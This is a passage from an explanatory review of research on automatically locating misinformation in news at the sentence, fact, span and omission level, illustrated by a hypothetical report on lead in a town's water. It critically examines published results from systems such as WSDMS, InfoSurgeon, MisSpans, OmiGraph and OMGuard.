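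The choice of what to highlight affects how well people spot errors. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people compared AI-written responses with their sources. One version highlighted only source sentences that supported the response, and another also highlighted those that contradicted it. Participants judged contradicted statements correctly 23.4% of the time with the first version and 51.9% with the second. Highlighting only the support seemed to work slightly worse than no highlighting, perhaps because it made the check look complete. All the highlights came from correct annotations, so a real detector would probably help less. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting supporting facts helped people check AI answers about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more likely to accept an answer.

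In *WSDMS*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) had six people judge 120 news articles, either with related social media posts or with the sentences that the WSDMS software had marked as false and the conversations linked to them. Accuracy was 79.5% with the posts and 98.9% with the marked sentences. But people who saw the marks spent an average of three seconds on each article, far too little time to read it. They were probably trusting the software and would have accepted a wrong mark just as quickly.

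### Sentences

Labelling every sentence in thousands of articles would be very expensive, so Yang and colleagues trained WSDMS using only a true or fake label for each article. This method, called multiple instance learning, works because an accurate article has no false sentences and a fake one has at least one. If a sentence about the dangers of lead appears in both accurate and fake articles, software that treated it as false would misjudge the accurate ones, so training discourages this. Sentences that resemble those found only in fake articles can keep a high suspicion score.

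The false sentence in the water report reads like a true one, so the software needs information from outside the article. WSDMS gets that information from Twitter conversations about the article. In one example, an article reports that NASA will pay people $100,000 to stay in bed for 60 days, and the replies give the real payment and duration.

The software first turns every sentence and post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines the posts in each conversation, giving more weight to some than to others, and links the conversation to any sentence that is similar enough. It then estimates the probability that each sentence is false from the sentence itself and its linked conversations. Finally, it calculates a score for the article:

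article score = sum over all sentences of (weight × probability that the sentence is false)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for sentences that closely match the headline. This can keep the true sentences from hiding a false one in the average. Suppose an article has 20 sentences, and the software gives the false one a 0.9 probability of being false and the others 0.1. With equal weights, the article would score only 0.14. If the false sentence matches the headline closely enough to get half the total weight, the score rises to 0.5. But a false sentence that has little to do with the headline would get little weight.

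During training, the software compares the article score with the true label and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. It never sees a sentence label. Three annotators labelled sentences in the test articles so that the researchers could measure the results:

| Test articles | F1 for articles | F1 for sentences | Accuracy for sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (PolitiFact) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 64% |
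| Celebrities (GossipCop) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 64% |
| General news (BuzzNews) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 66% |

WSDMS beat rival systems trained on sentence labels. The best rival had an F1 of 0.57 to 0.58, but the rivals trained on a much smaller set of articles. When WSDMS trained on the same small set, its F1 fell to 0.52 to 0.53. Its advantage therefore came from its larger training set, which was possible because article labels are easy enough to collect in large numbers.

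The sentence scores are less impressive than they look. Judging from the published precision, recall and accuracy, about half of the tested sentences in the first two datasets were false. A program that flagged every sentence would then have an F1 of about 0.67, slightly higher than WSDMS, although its accuracy would be only about 50%. The same figures imply that WSDMS wrongly flagged nearly 40% of true sentences. These estimates may be off, because half seems too high a share of false sentences when two thirds of the test articles were accurate. Yang and colleagues may have used equal numbers of true and false sentences, or averaged the scores over both labels.

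The method also depends on people discussing the article. The test articles had roughly 900 to 4,100 posts each on average, but a report on Harnby's water might get a dozen. Those posts would help only if somebody had looked up the council's results, since angry replies from residents who believed the report would mislead the method.

Researchers can locate falsehoods in speech at a similar level of detail. For *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*, Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026) transcribed more than 500 videos and marked over 2,400 segments containing claims that fact-checkers had examined. Their software identified the segments containing misinformation with an F1 score of 0.68.

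### Knowledge elements

*InfoSurgeon* (Fung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) marks false facts instead of sentences. It turns an article into a graph, with people, places and objects as points and the relations and events that connect them as links. An extraction program finds these in the text, captions and images, choosing from 61 types of relation and 144 types of event. It merges mentions of the same person or thing and connects well-known names to their Wikipedia pages.

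The system then adds points for the article's text as a whole, each image and caption, and details such as the author and date. A neural network passes information along the links, so its assessment of one fact can depend on the photograph or on related facts. Finally, the system labels each link true or false. In one example, an article about the Battle of Fort McHenry in 1814 included the destruction of the World Trade Center. InfoSurgeon marked the link between the British and the twin towers as false, using background knowledge about when the towers stood.

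No collection of articles with labelled false facts existed, so Fung and colleagues made one from 15,000 Voice of America reports. They altered each report's graph by swapping an entity, adding a relation or event, or replacing part of the graph with part of another article's. A language model then wrote a new article from the altered graph. The software had recorded every change, so it could label the altered links false and the others true. The researchers also considered deleting facts, but decided that omissions would be too hard to detect and label.

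These labels are only approximate because the language model could add mistakes of its own. In one example, the only intended change was to move a team of bicycle makers from Zambia to Fiji, but the new article describes the team as two Californians and, two sentences later, as 25 young men.

InfoSurgeon identified fake articles in this collection with 92.1% accuracy but was much worse at finding the false facts. Its F1 for links was 31.3%, compared with 16.9% for random guessing. The F1 was 36.5% when the only alterations were swapped entities. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they are F-scores. If precision and recall were about equal, an F1 of 31% would mean that about seven in ten of the links the system marked as false were true, and that it missed about seven in ten of the false ones.

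Part of the gap between the article and link scores comes from the different measures used, since F1 is usually low when false items are rare. As with PropaNews, the article score may also partly reflect signs of machine writing, since a language model wrote all the fake articles and none of the real ones. A version of InfoSurgeon without the graph, which used general representations of the text, images and captions, still reached 90.4%.

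#### Comparing several articles about one event

An article can be consistent with itself and still contradict other reports. In *Cross-document Misinformation Detection based on Event Graph Reasoning*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore built a graph for each article in a group about the same story and linked the events that seemed to be the same. In one of their examples, two real reports said that Rosanne Boyland died of a drug overdose during the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, while a fake one said that the police killed her.

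For their tests, the researchers replaced half of the articles in each group with machine-written fakes in which they had swapped entities. The table gives the F1 score for finding the false events, as a percentage.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Full system | Without links between articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IED | 16.3 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| TL17 | 19.4 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Crisis | 21.7 | 48.5 | 47.8 |

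The system detected false events much better than guessing, but removing the links between articles made almost no difference, so it must have found most of them from clues within each article, such as a swapped name that didn't fit. The links did help it decide which articles were fake. In a reduced system that judged articles without using the event verdicts, adding the links raised F1 for articles from 80.6 to 84.6 on IED and from 86.6 to 89.0 on TL17, with no real change on Crisis.

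In one of the system's failures, the extraction program overlooked the false place name, so there was nothing to compare. In another, no other article mentioned the false event. The method also assumes that real reports agree with each other and fake ones don't, but Wu and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories often agree closely. In Harnby, there may be only one original report, and any website that copied it would repeat the wrong reading.

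### Spans

A span can be as short as one word. In *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could mark false spans in 280 fake news stories totalling 1,749 sentences. Most of the stories came from an earlier project in which crowd workers had rewritten real reports on subjects such as business, sport and politics. Another 40 were fake celebrity stories that had circulated online.

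The models received the real story alongside the fake one, so the task required no search for evidence and no knowledge of the events. They only had to compare two short texts and mark each difference with as few words as possible. Two annotators did the same work by hand.

The researchers scored the marks in two ways. In one story, California's clean-air agency votes to "reevaluate" its emissions standards, whereas in the real one it votes to "push ahead" with them. The annotators marked only "reevaluate", but several models marked "reevaluate their stricter emissions standards". Overlap scoring counts this as a full match because the two marks share a word. Exact scoring, despite its name, gives partial credit. It divides the marked text into the part that both the annotators and the model marked and the part that only the model marked. This example therefore has one match and one false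 alarm, for an F1 of 0.67.

| | Exact F1 | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Agreement between the two annotators | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Showing a model one worked example hardly changed the best scores. (Scores for separate subjects are hard to trust. DeepSeek's exact score for each of the seven subjects is higher than its overall score, which is impossible if both use the same method on the same stories.)

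Disagreements about where a span begins and ends lower the exact scores, even for people. One fake story says that a footballer's "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last". One annotator marked the whole phrase, and the other marked "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated" separately. The published agreement was calculated after the annotators had settled such disputes in a sample of 30 stories, so it is somewhat inflated. The annotators had also practised together for several rounds, while the models received only brief instructions.

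But boundaries explain little of the gap between models and people. Even with overlap scoring, which mostly ignores boundaries, the best model reached only about half the annotators' score. Liu and colleagues found that the best models were mostly right about the text they marked as false, and that the bigger problem was the false text they missed.

Models often missed some of the errors when a sentence contained several. One sentence about international applications to American universities had six marked spans, including a wrong percentage, "increase" where the real story reported a drop, and an invented time period. Models also had difficulty with subtle changes of meaning. Some overlooked the word "controversy" in a story about the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, where the real report said "hoax".

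Some of the other misses matter less. The annotators marked spelling mistakes such as "recieved" because they can be a sign of an unreliable source. DeepSeek sometimes identified these mistakes in its reasoning but didn't label them as misinformation, which seems sensible.

#### Different from the reference, or false?

The annotators also marked any detail that the real story didn't mention, even though it might be true. *MisSpans* therefore measures how well a model finds differences from one reference text, which isn't quite the same as finding falsehoods. If the reference for the water report were the council's table of lead readings, every sentence about the pipe replacement would count as misinformation.

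A useful tool would have to separate details that the reference contradicts from those it doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models the correct spans and asking them to choose a category for each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose correctly 64% of the time. The models were better at explaining errors when they had both the correct span and the correct category. Claude's explanations had an average similarity of 0.80 to the annotators', though both sets of explanations followed templates.

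#### Newer results

*MisSpans* tested only models from 2025 or earlier and didn't train any of them for the task. Newer or specially trained models may do considerably better, but nobody appears to have tested them on these stories.

Newer evidence comes from a related task, marking details in AI-written text that a reference doesn't support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six collections of such text, with 6,461 examples in total. The best detector had an average F1 of 0.52 for marking the right words, but its performance depended heavily on having trained on material from one of the collections. Its F1 was 0.84 on summaries from that collection, compared with 0.32 and 0.36 on summaries from two others.

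GPT-5-mini, which had no special training, had an F1 of 0.50. Its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the spans that annotators had marked, so it often found the right place but marked too many or too few words. GPT-5.4 then examined the missed spans and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the annotators. If this is right, only about 9% of all the spans were real misses, but no person checked GPT-5.4's judgments.

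Training can also help. Su et al. (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, rewarded a model for marking the right spans, and it outperformed reasoning models that were not trained this way. A similar approach might work for news if someone could collect enough labelled articles.

### Marking the error in the water report

In the water report, the false claim is in a sentence that also mentions the 40 taps and the primary school. Each level of detail would mark it differently:

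| Level | What the software needs | What it would mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | articles labelled true or fake for training, and posts about the new article | the whole sentence, including three true claims |
| Knowledge element | a program that can extract the fact, and background knowledge, images or other reports to compare it with | (highest lead reading, exceeds, legal limit) |
| Span | a correct account of the test | "above" |

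Marking the whole sentence would show the editor where to look, but it could also make readers doubt that the inspectors tested the school. Marking the knowledge element is more precise, if the extraction program recognises it. InfoSurgeon's published examples involve relations such as who attacked whom or who was near what, and it may not cover a comparison between a laboratory reading and a legal limit. Marking only the word "above" is the most precise, but the software would first have to retrieve the council's results, whereas *MisSpans* supplied the correct story.

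*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov et al., 2026) describes a single system that checks individual facts and marks the words the evidence doesn't support. The system extracts simple facts, tracks which words they came from, and adds detail one step at a time. For a sentence about mushrooms from northern China, it might first check that the mushrooms grow in China and then that they grow in northern China. If the evidence supports only the first statement, the system marks "northern".

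Enoki located unsupported words better than every other tested system on two of three collections of AI-written answers, but detectors trained on the third collection did better there. The task is also difficult for people. Two annotators who marked 100 answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58).

Step-by-step checking would work well if the newspaper had got the month of the water test wrong, because Enoki could accept that inspectors sampled 40 taps and mark only "March". With the actual error, Enoki might mark the wrong words. It marks words in the object of a fact, and an extractor might treat "was above" as the relation and "the legal limit" as the object. Enoki would then correctly reject the fact but highlight "the legal limit", even though those words are accurate. An editor could still find the mistake if the software displayed the rejected fact next to the council's reading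 of 4 micrograms.

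## Articles whose every statement is true but which still mislead

Claim checkers can only catch articles that contain a false claim. Suppose that one of Harnby's 40 taps really did have 14 micrograms of lead per litre in March, above the limit of 10. The council replaced a corroded fitting, and in early April the inspectors retested all 40 taps and found nothing above 4 micrograms. Two weeks later, the newspaper correctly reports that the highest reading in March was above the limit. The article's other 19 claims are also correct, but it leaves out the retest. Residents would conclude that their water contains too much lead, which is no longer true.

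A perfect claim checker would pass this article because the evidence supports all 20 of its claims. If an editor flags any article containing a claim the checker rejects, this one will be caught only if the checker wrongly rejects a true claim, so a more accurate checker is less likely to catch it.

These articles lead readers to infer something false without the reporter having to state it. This differs from a false causal link that disappears when software splits a sentence, because the original article does state that link.

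### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best evidence that such stories matter comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They looked at links that Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when vaccination was getting under way. A story can change behaviour on a large scale only if it persuades people and many people see it, so the researchers measured persuasion and exposure separately and combined them.

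VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that researchers ran to measure persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They answered questions before and after about their willingness to get vaccinated. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average.

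The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles. A separate group rated the headlines on several qualities, including how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, and whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers accounted for that suggestion, whether a headline was false made no significant difference to its effect.

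They then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular vaccine links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's viewing figures. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links received 2.7 billion views, but misinformation flagged by fact-checkers accounted for 0.3% of them. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was probably responsible.

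The study estimated that unflagged "vaccine-skeptical" stories lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user, 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, so the unflagged stories had a larger effect only because they were viewed more often. The flagged stories had 8.7 million views, so the less persuasive unflagged stories would have needed more than 400 million to have 46 times the effect.

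This estimate depends on some large assumptions. The experiments tested only 130 headlines, so the effects of about 99% of the links are predicted rather than measured. Participants also reported their intentions soon after seeing a headline, and some people would have forgotten it within days or got vaccinated anyway. Adding up the effects of separate links seems to assume that the tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls the figure of about 3 million lost vaccinations a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". Since 2.3% of Facebook's 233 million US users is about 5.4 million people, the figure implies that just over half of the lost intentions would have led to a vaccination.

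The factor of 46 also compares unflagged links with flagged ones, not true stories with false ones. The unflagged links may include falsehoods that no fact-checker reviewed, as well as fair reports of real risks, which can lower vaccination intentions without misleading anyone. Flagged links had few views partly because Facebook reduced their distribution, so the result doesn't show that fact-checking was pointless. The data also left out videos, photos and text posts. But even if the factor were ten times too high, the unflagged links would still have had more than four times the effect of the flagged ones.

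### Comparing an article with other accounts

Allen gives another example from before the 2020 US election, when the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Software might find such an omission by comparing a story with other reports of the same event.

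*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system built to do this. It collects news from the three days before the article appeared and selects the items with the most similar content. It splits the article and these items into sentences, and a language model looks for information that the article leaves out. For each omission, the model also suggests a motive, such as playing down the political reasons for an action.

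Like InfoSurgeon, OmiGraph builds a graph for a neural network to analyse, but each point in OmiGraph's graph is a sentence. Some links connect sentences within one article, and others connect the article to the outside coverage and record the suggested motives. The system then combines the network's result with an ordinary detector's output to label the article real or fake.

Adding OmiGraph improved all nine detectors in the study. BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on English posts and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones. But the test posts were labelled fake or real, so these scores don't measure how well the system recognises true but misleading text. In the paper's main example, a post claims that Chicago officially adopted a policy of protecting "criminal aliens" who prey on residents. OmiGraph detected that the post left out the city's dispute with the Trump administration over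 funding, but a claim checker could have rejected the post without that information.

The researchers also tested what happens when no other coverage is available and a language model has to imagine what an article might have left out. These are the results on the English posts:

| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.711 |
| BERT with imagined omissions | 0.734 |
| BERT with imagined omissions, using a list of eight common types | 0.742 |
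| BERT with omissions found in other coverage | 0.753 |

More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require any real missing facts. The language model's guesses about the motives behind an article may be a useful signal in themselves, but an editor couldn't publish an imagined omission as a correction.

In Harnby, OmiGraph could find the retest only if another outlet had covered it in the three days before the newspaper's report. It could not use the council's April results if they were only on the council's website. A follow-up, *Latent Causal Void* (2026), writes out the missing fact so that the system can use its content. The written fact would be more useful to an editor than a suggested motive, but the software still has to find it somewhere.

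Lee and Lee measure omission by comparing an article's nouns with those in a fact-checker's full account of the same subject. Concealment is the share of the full account's nouns that are missing from the article, and overstatement is the share of the article's nouns that are missing from the full account. In their example, the full account has the nouns "sterilisation", "disinfectant", "lung", "disease" and "prevention", while the article has "disinfectant", "lung", "disease" and "causing". The article leaves out "sterilisation" and "prevention", two of the full account's five nouns, so concealment is 0.4. One of the article's four nouns, "causing", is not in the full account, so overstatement is 0.25.

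The 43 false articles in their study scored higher on both measures than the 43 real ones, and a simple classifier separated the two groups with 92% accuracy. These results are less convincing than they seem because the false articles were about 40% shorter, which left less room for the full account's nouns, and many of the real articles were copies of the full account. The paper also gives two different values, 1.4 and 14.2, for what appears to be the same statistical test.

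Even with better data, counting nouns can't show which omissions matter. If the full account of Harnby's water had 100 different nouns, leaving out the retest might remove only two, for a concealment score of 0.02. Leaving out the lead pipes and the advice about children might remove 20, but readers would still know the water was safe.

### Checking the conclusion instead of the statements

Another approach is to work out what readers will conclude and check whether it is true. Readers of the Harnby report would conclude that the town's tap water currently exceeds the legal limit for lead. Software could check this conclusion like any other claim, and the April results would refute it.

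*Beware of deception* (2023) offers an early version of this idea, defining a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. For example, a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's electronic census leaves out that the government would supply them. The paper's system detects half-truths and edits them into truthful statements.

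*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture. Previews matter because people share more than 75% of links on social media without opening them, according to research the paper cites. A language model first describes what someone would understand from the preview, then what they would understand from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the difference substantially changes the nature or implications of the event.

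The researchers used this method to build a collection of 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. They kept only previews on which two language models agreed, and then trained a small model, OMGuard, to make the same comparison. The table shows how it did on 1,000 test previews:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
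| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 16% |

OMGuard is as accurate overall as a model almost 30 times its size, but it raises many more false alarms. If one preview in ten were misleading, about 38% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 68% of the larger model's. Real previews would probably also be harder to judge, because requiring the two models to agree removed many borderline cases.

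OMGuard can catch a misleading headline only when the full article contains the fact the headline omits. It could catch the headline about the doctor because the article beneath it said that the cause of death was uncertain. The Harnby report would escape it, since neither the headline nor the text mentions the retest. A detector would have to compare the report with the council's records, which brings back the difficulties of finding evidence.

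Some articles do contain the faulty inference. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that highlights possible fallacies and explains them in cautiously worded notes, leaving the judgment to the reader. One example is the claim that global warming saves lives because deaths from extreme weather in the United States have fallen by more than 98% in a century. Even if the statistic is correct, it doesn't support the conclusion. The extension would have little to highlight in the Harnby report, because readers make the mistaken inference themselves.

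### Which omissions matter

Every article leaves something out. The Harnby reporter might have left out the laboratory's name, the history of the pipes, the results in neighbouring towns and what the opposition thinks of the council. A detector that flagged articles for any missing fact would flag all journalism, so it needs a standard for which facts matter, and people with different views will disagree about that standard.

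One of OmiGraph's own examples illustrates the risk of reading motives into omissions. A real post described a power company's inspection of its equipment in Nanjing. OmiGraph flagged that the post didn't mention tight electricity supplies in southern China, and suggested that the motive was to avoid worrying people about their service. A simpler explanation is that the post was about a routine inspection. The system instructs its language model to treat omissions as intentional, which probably explains why the model produced a motive.

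The danger is greater in politics. In one example from *What's Left Unsaid?*, a preview presents an immigration operation as a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article highlights concerns that the operation was too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. A supporter of the operation might consider the preview a fair summary and the concerns a side issue. To that person, a platform that labelled the preview misleading would seem to be taking sides.

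Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested how much ratings of media bias depend on the definition raters are given. In their study, 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. Each participant received one of three definitions of "context bias": leaving out relevant facts, treating the two sides' sources unequally, or adding unnecessary emotional details. Changing the definition moved the average rating by up to 0.21 points. When four language models rated the same articles, their averages moved by 0.71 to 0.78 points, so a detector's results could depend heavily on which definition its developers chose.

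A bigger problem for people was that they disagreed when using the same definition. Their agreement on context bias was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for political bias. Participants had no fuller account to compare the articles with, so those looking for omissions may have had to guess what was missing. Participants' political orientation had almost no effect on average ratings, which is mildly reassuring, but the articles came from outlets on the left, centre and right, so opposite reactions to them could have cancelled out.

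We can test whether an omission matters by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether readers change their conclusions. Suppose that 200 people read the Harnby report as published and another 200 read it with one added sentence about the retest. If 80% of the first group and 15% of the second think the water is currently over the limit, the omission matters. If the added sentence instead names the laboratory and the share stays at 80%, the reporter was right to leave the name out.

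The tester also has to know which conclusion is correct, because an added fact can change readers' conclusions by misleading them. For example, a sentence about a pupil who fell ill in March might convince even more readers that the water is dangerous. The April results show whether it is, but not whether the council has neglected its pipes, so the test can't assess readers' differing opinions on that.

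OMGuard used a similar test with a language model in place of readers. It rewrote misleading headlines, adding at most three words, and kept a correction only if the model no longer classified the preview as misleading. Three human annotators checked the simulated interpretations, the labels and a sample of the corrections, with agreement of at least 0.81. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.18 for context bias, partly because it excludes borderline cases, but people probably agree more easily when they can see the missing information and have a specific conclusion to judge.

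Even when the result is clear, a platform still has to decide what to do with the article. Allen and colleagues call the choice between preventing harm and protecting free expression "an extremely challenging normative question". A "missing context" label can supply the missing fact, which interferes less with expression than hiding the story does.

The test also depends on which facts the tester knows. If the inspectors ran the taps for several minutes before the April retest, they could have flushed out lead that normally builds up overnight. Readers who learned only about the retest would decide that the water was safe, but learning about the flushing would give them good reason to doubt it again.
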